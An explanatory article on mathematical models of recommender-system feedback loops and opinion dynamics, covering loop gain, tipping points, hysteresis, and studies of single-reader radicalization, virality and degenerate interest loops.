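# Gradual Drift and Tipping Points in Models of Recommender Systems and Opinion Change

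## What do drift, tipping point, loop gain and damping mean here?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed or the songs in a playlist. It chooses using records of what that person and other people picked before. What people see can change what they think or like, which affects what they pick next, and the system uses those picks to make its next recommendations. Researchers model this feedback loop mathematically to find out how it affects opinions. The loop might shift opinions a little, in proportion to how strongly the system personalizes. Or there might be a level of personalization past which opinions split into camps, become extreme or get stuck.

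Models differ on which of these to expect. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) shows that even a single model can produce either, depending on how the platform weighs engagement against its other aims. The models differ partly because the research is new. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that opinion dynamics, the study of how people's views change as they influence one another, focused on contact between people and overlooked recommender systems.

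*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates one version of the loop. The system scores each item by its predicted relevance to a user and shows the items with the highest scores. The user picks something from the list or something else. Then the system retrains on the picks and scores everything again. Models of opinion change add a step in which whatever the user looks at also moves their opinion slightly.

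### The linear loop

Take one reader, and let x(t) be how far the reader's opinion lies to one side of neutral after t rounds. The simplest model of the loop is

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + b

where b is a constant push in each round, for instance a slight surplus of articles from one side. The number g is the loop gain: how large a disturbance is after one trip round the loop, as a fraction of its original size. Suppose some event nudges the reader by one unit. The reader clicks a little differently, the system adjusts its selection, and the new selection props up part of the nudge. Meanwhile friends, habits and other news pull the opinion back towards where it was. If 0.9 units remain at the start of the next round, g is 0.9. Damping is the collective name for whatever pulls back, and in this equation more damping simply means a smaller g.

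If x starts at 0, it is b after one round, b + gb after two, and b + gb + g²b after three. If g lies between 0 and 1, each new term is smaller than the one before, and the sum approaches a resting point at b/(1 − g). The loop therefore doubles the push b when g = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when g = 0.9.

| Loop gain g | Resting point | Rounds until half of a disturbance has gone |
|---|---|---|
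| 0.5 | 2b | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5b | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 10b | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 20b | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 100b | 69 |

The effect grows smoothly with g, but more steeply at higher values. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier. All of this is gradual drift, meaning opinion change that varies smoothly with the parameters, so that a small enough change in the system has a small effect. A platform could move its users a long way without any tipping point, and someone who measured the effect at only two settings might easily mistake the steep part of the curve for a threshold.

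At g = 1 the loop stops settling, and every round adds another b. At g = 1.1 each disturbance grows. With b = 1 and a start at zero, x is 1, then 2.1, then 3.3, about 16 after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. The formula still gives a balance point, −10b, but it is unstable because any deviation from it grows by 10% a round. So g = 1 is a tipping point, a parameter value at which the set of stable outcomes changes, in this case from one to none. If g is negative, the loop overcorrects and x jumps from side to side, settling only if g stays above −1.

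Climate scientists use the same formula for warming that causes further warming. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) puts the gain of one such feedback at 0.605, for a multiplier of 2.53. Roe and Baker argued in 2007 that the formula's steepness turns a modest, symmetric uncertainty about the gain into a lopsided uncertainty about warming, with a long tail of extreme values. For example, a gain of 0.7, give or take 0.1, means a multiplier of 3.3 that could be as low as 2.5 or as high as 5. Zaliapin and Ghil objected in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) that the formula holds only for small changes, and that the range in which it holds shrinks to nothing as the gain approaches 1. When they kept the next term of the expansion, which describes how the response bends, the response at a gain of 1 became finite and proportional to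 the square root of the push.

Their objection also applies to opinions. The formula 1/(1 − g) is a decent guide well below the threshold, but near or above it the outcome depends on how the loop's response is nonlinear.

### Saturation, forks and folds

London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed sideways under the crowd on its opening day in 2000, is a physical example of a loop that crosses its threshold and then levels off. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021), by Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, traces the swaying to a loss of damping. People trying to keep their balance on a moving deck push it, on average, slightly in the direction it is already moving, so each walker cancels a little of the bridge's own damping. Above a critical number of walkers, about 165 according to *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), no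 damping is left and the sway grows. In the 2021 paper's simplest simulation, the sway grows without limit, which could not happen on a real bridge, but it levels off in the simulations where walkers adjust the timing of their steps.

Opinions presumably level off as well. A feed has only so many slots, and the tenth article on a subject tends to move a reader less than the first. Modellers express this with a saturating function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which turns the loop into

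x(t+1) = tanh(g·x(t)) + b

For small x, tanh(gx) is almost the same as gx, so small disturbances still grow once g exceeds 1. But the curve flattens as x moves away from zero, which lowers the gain for any additional disturbance. With g = 1.1 and no push, an opinion that starts slightly above zero climbs to about 0.50 and stays there, because the local gain has fallen to 0.82. An opinion that starts slightly below zero ends at −0.50, so saturation has replaced runaway growth with two new stable outcomes.

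When the resting points are plotted against g, the graph shows a single flat line at zero up to g = 1. There the line splits into two stable branches, one curving up and the other down, and a middle branch that continues at zero but is no longer stable. A bifurcation is the mathematical event at a tipping point, when equilibria appear, vanish or lose stability, and this one is called a pitchfork. Its outer branches leave zero continuously, with the upper one at 0.17 when g = 1.01, 0.50 when g = 1.1 and 0.86 when g = 1.5. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) relays a distinction between "safe" and "dangerous" bifurcations. In a safe one, such as a pitchfork of this shape, the new stable state lies near the old one, while in a dangerous one it is unrelated to the old one.

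Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020) modelled a whole group using this mechanism in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*. Each person's opinion decays towards neutral at a rate called resistance. Saturating influence from other people, multiplied by an attention parameter, drives it away from neutral. When attention is low, everybody stays close to neutral. At a critical level of attention, which is proportional to the resistance, the neutral state becomes unstable and the group forms opinions even if nobody has any evidence for one option over the other. The ratio of attention to resistance corresponds to loop gain.

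Real loops are seldom perfectly balanced, and a small constant push b splits the pitchfork into two separate curves. On the side the push favours, the resting point follows one smooth curve past g = 1. The other stable outcome appears only at some higher g, at a distance from the first. It forms at a fold, also called a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable resting point appear together. If g then falls, the two merge and vanish. Near the old threshold, g = 1, the loop is extremely sensitive to the push. A push of b = 0.001 moves the resting point to about 0.14 at g = 1, but only to 0.002 at g = 0.5. *Extreme sensitivity and climate tipping points* (Ashwin and von der Heydt, 2019) describes the same sensitivity in climate models, where the ordinary linear response breaks down near a tipping point.

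A fold also makes some changes hard to reverse. With g at 1.5 and b at zero, a reader's opinion can settle on the negative side, at −0.86. If b then rises slowly, the opinion rises gradually to −0.44, at b = 0.138. At that value the negative resting point vanishes, and the opinion moves to about +1.06. Returning b to zero only lowers the opinion to +0.86. To bring it back to the negative side, b has to fall below −0.138. This is an example of hysteresis, where reversing the parameter change that caused a shift does not by itself reverse the shift. Between those two values of b, the loop is bistable: it has two stable outcomes under the same parameters, and the starting point or chance determines which one occurs.

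The gap between the two thresholds can be wide. In the simple climate model of Zaliapin and Ghil, the Earth freezes over if sunlight drops to about 0.9 times its present strength, and thaws only if it then rises to about 1.85 times. A feedback doesn't always create a tipping point, however. If the planet's reflectivity in the same model changes gradually enough with temperature, the fold disappears and one smooth curve remains, because the feedback isn't steep enough anywhere to produce a second outcome.

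### Three meanings of "sudden"

Crossing a threshold in a parameter can change a system slowly over time, even if the change looks sudden on a graph with that parameter on the horizontal axis. With g = 1.01 in the saturating loop, a disturbance grows by only 1% a round, and one that starts at 0.001 needs more than 500 rounds to get near its new resting point. If a round is a day, that takes over a year, and a user would probably call the change drift.

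A heavily damped loop can change quickly without crossing a threshold. At g = 0.5, the linear loop covers half of its total change in the first round. The pace at which a parameter changes can also matter. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by a bifurcation, by noise and by the rate of parameter change. In noise-induced tipping, random kicks carry the state beyond the pull of its resting point. In rate-dependent tipping, the changing parameter moves the resting point itself, and the state lags behind. The lag is longer when the resting point moves faster or the pull towards it is weaker. If the lag exceeds the distance over which the pull works, the state escapes, even though the resting point remains stable at every setting along the way. In a loop of this type, an overnight redesign could therefore cause tipping that the same redesign, made in small steps over a year, would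 not.

"Sudden" can also refer to early chance events that decide the outcome. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) model people who choose in sequence between two options after seeing how popular each is. Their analysis centers on the influence curve, which gives the probability that the next person picks an option at each level of its current popularity. The option's popularity rises where the curve is above the diagonal, meaning that the probability exceeds the current popularity, and falls where the curve is below it. As popularity increases, a crossing from above to below the diagonal is therefore a stable equilibrium, and a crossing from below to above is an unstable one. If there are two stable crossings, identical starting conditions can lead to opposite results, and the first few choices may determine which result occurs.

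They use "lock-in" to mean a lasting majority for the option with less inherent appeal. An option's chances jump when its popularity passes 50%, and the less appealing option's handicap is the gap between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. They prove that lock-in is possible whenever the jump is larger than the handicap. With a jump of 0.2 and a handicap of 0.1, the probability of lock-in is at least 13%.

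They then reanalysed three experiments that had run the same questions in several separate groups. Lock-in occurred for 28 of the 29 questions that met the condition and for 5 of the 26 that did not. The fit is striking, but the main analysis estimated and tested the curves on the same data, and a check on separate data was limited by the small amount available. Subjects also saw popularity information rather than a personalized feed. Still, the experiments establish that chance can decide between two lasting outcomes while every parameter stays constant.

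### Four models of how people influence each other

Most models of the loop take their rules for how people's opinions change from a small set of older models. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) review these older models in *Opinion dynamics* and note that different rules for individual change lead to different and sometimes conflicting conclusions about what causes polarization (the gathering of opinions in two separated groups).

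In the DeGroot model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and their contacts' current opinions. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and people give their own view some weight, the group always ends in agreement. Disagreement dies out because its loop gain is below 1. A shift that everybody shares has a loop gain of exactly 1, since averaging identical opinions changes nothing.

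The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor for each person, a fixed initial opinion (or prejudice) that goes into the average at every step with a constant weight. The anchor acts purely as damping, and because people have different anchors, disagreement can last indefinitely.

In bounded confidence models, people still average opinions, but only with those whose opinions lie within a threshold distance of their own. In the Hegselmann–Krause version, everyone averages at once over all the opinions within range. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch version, random pairs meet and move towards each other if they are within range. For opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a very large population, the Deffuant–Weisbuch model reaches full agreement if the threshold exceeds 0.5, and smaller thresholds can leave separate clusters that no longer affect one another.

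In the voter model, there are only two opinions, and at each step a random person copies a random contact instead of averaging. Any finite, connected population eventually becomes unanimous. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, an opinion's chance of taking over equals its initial share. An opinion that starts with 30% support takes over in 30% of runs and dies out in the rest. Its average support across many runs stays at 30% throughout.

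## When does one reader's opinion drift, and when can it end up on either side?

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models one reader, one issue, and a news aggregator that learns from the reader's clicks. The reader's opinion follows the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, which keeps pulling it back toward a fixed prejudice. Recommendations shift the opinion by an amount that varies smoothly with every setting in the model, but the number of points where the opinion can settle changes from one to two at a threshold.

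### The reader and the recommender

The reader's opinion o(t) lies between −1 and +1. Every article argues for one side of the issue, so its position p(t) is either −1 or +1. After an article arrives, the opinion becomes

o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

where o₀ is the prejudice, which is also the reader's starting opinion. The weights α, β and γ give the importance of prejudice, memory and the new article. None of them is negative and they add up to 1, so the opinion is always a weighted average and can't run off the scale, as interests can in some models without an anchor.

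The reader then clicks on the article or ignores it. The probability of a click is

½ + ½·o(t)·p(t)

which rises with agreement. A neutral reader clicks on half of everything, while a reader at 0.30 clicks on 65% of the plus articles and 35% of the minus articles. Confirmation bias enters the model only here. The opinion update gives every article the same weight, whether or not the reader clicks.

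The recommender can't observe the reader's opinion, so it tracks what share of each side's articles the reader has clicked on so far. It shows an article from the leading side, the one with the higher share, with probability 1 − ε, and one from the other side with probability ε. If the shares are tied, it chooses either side with equal probability. In the first two rounds it shows one article from each side, in random order, so that both sides have a record. ε controls exploration, and at ε = 0.5 the feed is completely random.

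### Two places to settle

Suppose the plus side keeps the lead. A share 1 − ε of the articles then has position +1 and a share ε has position −1, for an average position of 1 − 2ε. The long-run opinion is the one that the update reproduces when it receives this average. Since 1 − β equals α + γ, that opinion is

[α·o₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

If the minus side keeps the lead, the articles push the other way and the long-run opinion is

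[α·o₀ − γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

Both values depend on α and γ only through their ratio. Memory affects how fast the reader's opinion approaches either value, because each round shrinks a disturbance to a fraction β of its size as long as the lead doesn't change.

But a lead has to sustain itself. A reader whose opinion averages m clicks on a share (1 + m)/2 of the plus articles and (1 − m)/2 of the minus articles, so the gap between the two click rates approaches m. The plus side can therefore keep its lead only if the opinion it produces is above zero, and the minus side only if the opinion it produces is below zero. Both are possible when the prejudice is small enough:

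|o₀| < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε)

With α = 0.20, β = 0.70, γ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, settings that Rossi and colleagues used in their simulations, the boundary is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A reader with a prejudice of 0.30 is below this boundary and can end up near 0.50 or near −0.10. With random articles, the same reader would average 0.20, because a balanced supply pulls everybody towards the middle. The opinion keeps moving around these values, typically by about 0.06 with the recommender on, because articles from the other side still appear.

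A reader with a prejudice of 0.50 lies outside the boundary. If the minus side took the lead, this reader's opinion would fall to about 0.03. That is still positive, so plus articles would earn slightly more clicks and eventually regain the lead. The reader's opinion can therefore settle only at 0.63. But if γ(1 − 2ε) is larger than α, the boundary lies beyond 1, and any reader can end up on either side.

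The loop produces two outcomes for the same reason as the saturating loop with a gain above 1, but the recommender's response is a switch instead of an S-shaped curve. The response is flat except for a jump where the click rates are equal.

### How early clicks choose the side

For a reader inside the boundary, which side takes the lead depends on chance. With a prejudice of 0.30 and the weights above, the first two articles put the plus side ahead in 41% of cases, put the minus side ahead in 13%, and leave the two sides tied in 46%. A reader who ignores one agreeable headline and clicks on a disagreeable one then gets mostly minus articles, which move the opinion towards the point where the reader is in fact more likely to click on minus articles.

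The side that leads early can still lose its lead. In one run shown by Rossi and colleagues, minus articles dominate the early phase and plus articles dominate the rest. How long such a reversal remains possible depends on how much the click rates for the two sides differ. At an opinion of 0.50, the reader clicks on 75% of plus articles and 25% of minus articles, and showing five minus articles, which takes about a hundred rounds, is usually enough to confirm the plus side's lead. At −0.10, the rates are 45% for plus articles and 55% for minus articles. After a thousand rounds, the recommender has shown only about 50 plus articles, and the chance error in their click rate is around 7 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 10. For this reader, a minus lead can therefore be reversed for much longer than a plus lead.

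The boundary comes from an averaging argument that assumes one side leads throughout. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2022), in a talk under the same title, listed justifying their assumptions as an open problem, but the simulations support the result. They ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each prejudice with the weights above, and the outcomes closely matched the predicted boundary. They also tried 116 combinations of weights for a reader with a prejudice of 0.33. The share of runs with mostly plus articles ranged from half to all, and it changed sharply along a straight line, which is the shape the condition implies.

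### More exploration, fewer clicks

A platform can't easily change a reader's prejudice, but it can change ε. The table shows what happens to the reader with a prejudice of 0.30 as ε rises.

| ε | Opinion if plus leads | Click rate | Opinion if minus leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 75.8% | −0.13 | 56.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 72.5% | −0.10 | 54.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 68.7% | −0.07 | 52.7% |
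| 0.15 | 0.43 | 65.2% | −0.03 | 51.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 59.2% | none | none |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 50.0% | none | none |

The opinions in each column change gradually, but at ε = 0.20 the second outcome disappears. A reader who was on the minus side can then settle only on the plus side, 0.4 units away. The reader would probably stay there if ε were lowered again, an effect called hysteresis.

The move could still be slow. The recommender gives old clicks the same weight as new ones, so new clicks on plus articles must first outweigh a long history of clicks on minus articles. If ε jumped from 0.05 to 0.25, the reader's opinion would soon rise to about 0.03, but to take the lead, the plus side would on average need nearly twice as many rounds as the reader had already had. The opinion would shift slightly, stay almost the same for a long time, and then move to 0.37.

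Rossi and colleagues define opinion distortion as the difference from the result under random articles. Its size is D = γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ), which is 0.30 in the worked case. When the feed leans towards the reader's own side, the gain in click rate over random articles is

½(α/γ)·|o₀|·D + ½((α + γ)/γ)·D²

and when it leans the other way, the first term is subtracted. Exploration doesn't appear in this formula except through D, so for a given reader each level of distortion comes with a fixed gain in clicks. Halving the distortion from 0.30 to 0.15 lowers the gain from 22.5 to 7.9 percentage points for the reader with a prejudice of 0.30. For a neutral reader the gain falls to a quarter, because only the squared term is left. Mild personalization therefore earns a platform little relative to the distortion it causes, and a platform that cares only about clicks has a reason to go further.

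Most simulated readers ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with. Rossi and colleagues call this polarization, although radicalization is the more exact word for a single reader. In the worked case, every reader who stays on their own side becomes more extreme, unless their prejudice is already above 0.9. The reader who crosses from 0.30 to −0.10 ends up with a milder opinion.

### Does a headline persuade without a click?

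In this model, an article moves the reader's opinion even if the reader doesn't click on it. Rossi and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption. First, research on persuasion suggests that people often change their opinions after superficial judgements based on very little information, so a headline may be enough. Second, the assumption isolates the recommender's effect, because a reader who absorbs every article equally can become biased only through a biased feed. They call the assumption conservative, arguing that the bias could only be stronger if clicked articles alone had an influence.

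Whether they are right depends on what happens to the opinion in a round without a click. If it stays where it was, redoing the worked case with averages in place of individual clicks gives long-run opinions of about 0.52 and −0.10, and the boundary stays near 0.45. The reader on the plus side does end up slightly more extreme. But random articles now leave the reader at 0.30 instead of 0.20, because selective clicking cancels the moderating effect of a balanced supply. Relative to that baseline, the recommender moves the reader by 0.22 on the plus side, less than before, and by 0.40 on the minus side, more than before.

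Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, assume instead that an opinion drifts back towards the prejudice when the reader doesn't click. The article drops out of the average, and the remaining two weights are scaled up:

o(t+1) = [α·o₀ + β·o(t)] / (α + β)

With the same weights as before, the reader with a prejudice of 0.30 now averages about 0.47 if the plus side leads and 0.09 if the minus side leads. Since 0.09 is positive, the minus side can't keep its lead, and only one outcome remains. The boundary has dropped from 0.45 to 0.21. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that α is at least as large as β, which would make the pull after an ignored headline even stronger than it is here.

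The threshold exists under all three rules, but its position depends heavily on whether an ignored headline persuades the reader, has no effect, or gives the reader time to recover. The conservative-assumption argument fails under the last rule, at least for this reader.

The same assumption determines whether readers can protect themselves. If headlines persuade, refusing to click doesn't stop the influence. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), recommended content influences readers only when they click on it, and a reader who notices a drift beyond some tolerance divides their click probability by a constant factor. If constant clicking would carry the reader past the tolerance, the click probability goes to zero in the long run. A reader without social contacts then returns to their original opinion, while one with contacts is still influenced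 indirectly through friends who keep clicking. Not clicking also means losing the value of the content, so the strategy is worthwhile only for readers who care enough about keeping their opinion. These proofs hold the recommendation constant, so they don't cover a recommender that reacts to falling clicks.

Researchers can't yet tell from the data which rule is closest to the truth. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their model "remains hard to validate" because good data on the whole loop are scarce.

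### What moderate content and virality change

The other strong assumption is that every article takes an extreme position. It goes together with the click rule, under which readers click more on extreme articles from their own side. If the rule also covered moderate articles, a reader at 0.30 would click on 65% of articles at +1 but only about 55% of articles that matched their opinion exactly, so moderate articles would compete poorly with extreme ones from the same side.

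In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Ella Davidson and Mengbin Ye simulate 500 users who prefer content close to their own view. The users watch short videos, each with a fixed stance between −1 and +1, and like, dislike or ignore them. The probability of a like depends on the distance between the user's opinion and the video's stance. For example, a user at 0.30 almost always likes a neutral video and likes one at +1 about half the time. Users also watch a video for longer when it leans strongly towards their own side, and the longer they watch, the more it influences them. Their opinions follow a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule in which the initial opinion has a weight of only 0.1.

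The recommender scores each stance by the user's past likes and watch time, and by the stance's recent popularity among all users. A virality weight ω sets the balance between the personal and the popular part. A second parameter sets how strictly the recommender picks the highest-scoring stance, and at low values the choice is nearly random. Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, both with a population gathered around neutral and with one already split into two camps.

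With only the two extreme stances available, engagement was above 90%, and both populations became much more polarized and more extreme. This agrees with the single-reader model. When one neutral stance was added, the result reversed: the neutral video went viral and opinions gathered around it. With four to nine stances, one video could still draw in most of the population, most effectively when one of the stances was neutral. From about eleven stances upwards, people mostly found a video close to their initial opinion, and the distribution of opinions changed little.

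The reversal at three stances comes partly from the watch-time rule. Everybody watches half of a neutral video, whatever their opinion, so nobody can scroll past it. A user who sees only neutral videos ends up with an opinion 18% as far from neutral as it was at the start. Davidson and Ye name this rule as a limitation because it makes neutral content less engaging than it should be, but it also guarantees that neutral content always has a substantial influence. They varied the number of stances only at ω = 0.5, so we can't tell whether a neutral video would win without help from its popularity.

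Davidson and Ye tested the virality weight separately, with eleven stances. Polarization and extremity increased when the weight was below 0.5, especially in the neutral population. Both fell substantially above 0.5, and Davidson and Ye describe a "phase transition-type behaviour" at that value. But they tested the weight in steps of 0.1, so the results can't distinguish a true threshold from a steep but smooth curve. As polarization fell, average watch time dropped to about 50%, but likes rose. This weakens the trade-off between clicks and distortion that holds when a recommender can only choose between two extremes.

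In an experiment with 21 stances and ω = 0.5, how strictly the recommender picks the top score also mattered most within a limited range, from about 14 to 18. Above 16, the neutral population's opinions were spread about a third more widely than at the start, and their average squared distance from neutral rose by 69%. At 14, however, there was a dip because a nearly neutral video went viral in some runs. Results at this setting varied widely between runs, which would be expected if chance decides between two kinds of outcome, as it does for the single reader.

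The already polarized population became slightly less polarized in this experiment. When Davidson and Ye raised the weight of the initial opinion from 0.1 to 0.8, polarization fell in the neutral population too, at every setting. They describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the effect on the neutral population had changed sign.

Virality helped in these simulations because the videos that went viral were always neutral or nearly neutral. Davidson and Ye, in *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, expect that an extreme video would radicalize users if it went viral, although this never happened in their runs. An extreme video is unlikely to go viral in the model because popularity counts likes from the whole population, and a video in the middle is close to more people's opinions than one at either end.

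### When individuals move and the population doesn't

In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) dropped the binary assumption and let articles take any position. They modelled a large population of readers who don't influence one another, and each reader's opinion updates by the same equation as in the single-reader model. The recommender repeats whichever recommendation has received the best response so far and tries a random new one at fixed intervals.

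The clearest result comes from the case without any new trials, where each reader keeps getting the first article position that chance assigned. Write h for α/(1 − β), the share of the long-run opinion that comes from prejudice. A reader with prejudice x₀ who keeps receiving position u₀ ends up at h·x₀ + (1 − h)·u₀. Now suppose that prejudices and article positions both follow a bell curve around zero with the same standard deviation σ. The final opinions also form a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation

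σ·√(h² + (1 − h)²)

while the typical reader (in the root-mean-square sense) has moved by √2·(1 − h)·σ.

If prejudice has almost no weight, h is close to 0. The final distribution of opinions is then nearly identical to the initial one, even though the typical reader has moved by 1.4 standard deviations. Readers have in effect swapped places, so opinion surveys of different random samples before and after would find no change. With the weights from the worked case, h is 2/3. The typical reader moves by 0.47 standard deviations, and the distribution becomes 25% narrower, which a large survey could detect.

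The effect therefore occurs only when the anchor is weak and the available articles resemble the existing range of opinions. When Lanzetti and colleagues simulated 5,000 readers with opinions between 0 and 2 and articles centred on 0, the whole distribution moved towards the articles. The clean example also contains no feedback, because the recommender never uses the readers' responses. Lanzetti and colleagues' simulations with regular new trials do include feedback, and the same mismatch between individual and population change appears when α is small and fades as α grows.

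Changes in opinion can also be hidden in the two-sided model. If as many readers cross from 0.30 to −0.10 as from −0.30 to 0.10, the population's average opinion stays the same. Of the readers who start at neutral, half end up near 0.30 and half near −0.30. Their average is still zero, but the change is visible in the distribution, which now has two peaks. Detecting the crossings requires following the same people over time.

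## What happens when nothing pulls a user's interests back?

In the single-reader model, a fixed prejudice limits how far the opinion can drift. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at Google's AI lab DeepMind studied what can happen without one in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). In their model, a user has a separate interest in each item, which can be one video or a whole category such as cookery. Each interest is a number μ, positive if the user likes the item and negative if not, with no upper or lower limit.

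The user's interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if they come back in between. They are strongly degenerate if that distance eventually exceeds every limit and stays above it. Jiang and colleagues also use two familiar terms in their own way. They use "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest in an item, even without contact with like-minded people. They use "filter bubble" to mean only that the system selects a limited range of content. These definitions let them study the user's response and the system's selection separately.

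### A threshold in the user's response

Suppose the system shows one item over and over. In the simplest version, each exposure changes the interest to

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

where k is the strength with which the current interest feeds its own change, and b is a constant push. This is the linear loop again, with a gain of 1 + k, so the tipping point is at k = 0. If k = 0.01 and b = 0, the interest doubles in about 70 exposures, and an interest of 0.1 passes 10 after 463. If k = −0.01, it fades away.

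Real responses vary from one exposure to the next, so Jiang and colleagues also proved two theorems for interests that move partly at random. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that there be a level of interest at or above which every exposure has a chance of raising the interest, and at or below which every exposure has a chance of lowering it.

Even a heavily damped loop can be weakly degenerate. If an interest loses 10% of its value at each exposure and then receives a random kick drawn from a bell curve, it will eventually pass any limit, because a long enough run of upward kicks will come sooner or later. But it spends less than a millionth of its time more than five standard deviations from its average. We can therefore learn almost nothing from weak degeneracy about whether a user is in trouble.

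Strong degeneracy requires two more conditions. A single exposure can't move the interest by more than some fixed amount, and the average movement at the extremes must be outwards by at least some fixed amount, up when interest is high and down when it is low. The interest is then certain to go to plus or minus infinity, and chance can determine which. The damped example doesn't meet the second condition because its average movement at the extremes is back towards the middle.

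### What the recommender controls

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's response determines whether interests degenerate, while the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. In the linear case, a user's interest in an item that appears every tenth round doubles in 700 rounds instead of 70, but k is still positive.

This depends on the assumption that interest in an item stays constant while the user isn't seeing it. Suppose interest instead fades by 0.1% in each round where the item doesn't appear. With k = 0.01, interest then grows only if the item appears in more than about 9% of rounds. The recommender's choices determine whether the item passes that threshold, so if interest does fade, those choices affect the outcome more than they do in the original model.

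To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items, with five items shown at each of 5,000 steps. The user's initial interest in each item was between −1 and 1. The user clicked on a shown item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the current interest in that item. This probability is 50% for a neutral item and 73% at μ = 1. A click changed the interest by δ, and no click changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01. They averaged the results over 30 runs and measured the speed of change as the distance between the user's current and initial interests across all items, divided by the number of steps.

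| Speed of degeneration | Algorithm | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ |
| 2nd | Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, known exactly |
| 3rd | Thompson sampling | Those that come top in random draws from the click rates consistent with past clicks |
| 4th | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items never shown before, then those with the highest plausible click rates |
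| Slowest | Random | Any five |

In this simulation, a user's interest in an item goes to infinity only if the item's δ is positive, which is the case for about half of the items. If δ is negative, a click lowers the interest and a missing click raises it, which pulls the interest back to neutral. Jiang and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that every interest must go to infinity.

Accurate prediction speeds up degeneration because it concentrates exposure. An algorithm that always shows the same five items gives each of them 5,000 exposures, enough to move the user's interest in it by up to 50. With random selection, each item gets about 250 exposures, and interest in it can move by up to 2.5. The Oracle shows items the user already likes, so the user clicks, interest in those items rises, and they stay in the top five. But the user's interest in the initial top five may grow slowly.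 The Optimal Oracle avoids this problem by using exact information about how interest responds to exposure. A system that plans ahead would need to learn this information.

This also explains why exploration can speed up degeneration. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's scores, degeneration was faster than without noise, because items with a higher δ sometimes appeared by luck, the user's interest in them grew, and they stayed in the top five. Increasing the noise further slowed degeneration again by spreading exposure over more items. In the single-reader model, by contrast, more exploration always meant less distortion.

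The only sure protection in this model is a cap on how often each item appears. With five slots per step and a cap of 100 showings per item, the system needs at least one new item every 20 steps, indefinitely. If the pool of items grows more slowly than linearly with time, the average number of showings per item rises without limit and eventually exceeds any cap.

A growing pool doesn't prevent degeneration by itself, though. In runs of 10,000 steps, both Oracles kept degenerating even when five new items arrived at every step, since nothing forced a change in their top-ranked items. Random selection and UCB stopped degenerating when the pool grew with the square root of time, although UCB still showed a slight upward tilt. Thompson sampling needed linear growth. A larger fixed pool slowed degeneration under these three algorithms but sped it up under both Oracles, because it contained more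 extreme items to find.

### Do interests really grow without limit?

A simulated user with an interest of 50 behaves almost the same as one with an interest of 5, who already clicks 99.3% of the time. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. They argue that unlimited interest in one type of content isn't a plausible prediction, so the model of the user must be wrong.

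Jiang and colleagues have a partial answer. Their theorems still apply when interest lies on a bounded scale, say from 0 to 1, if degeneration is redefined as approaching either end of the scale. This accounts for saturation but not boredom, because the change in interest depends only on its current level, not on how often or how recently the user has seen the item.

Experiments provide evidence for both growth and boredom. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each additional exposure to product images of a given shape raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In other studies, liking for a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These experiments are short, so they provide little evidence about whether months of similar videos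 would tire a user of a whole category.

Curmei and colleagues modelled three psychological effects. One is mere exposure, in which a user's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows. If the fraction is 0.1, the remaining distance shrinks by 10% each time an item is repeated, so the loop gain is 0.9 and the preference doesn't grow without limit. Another is hedonic adaptation, which pulls preferences back to a personal baseline. They prove that preferences stay bounded under any mixture of the three effects whose weights add up to no more than 1, because each update then averages the current preference with bounded targets.

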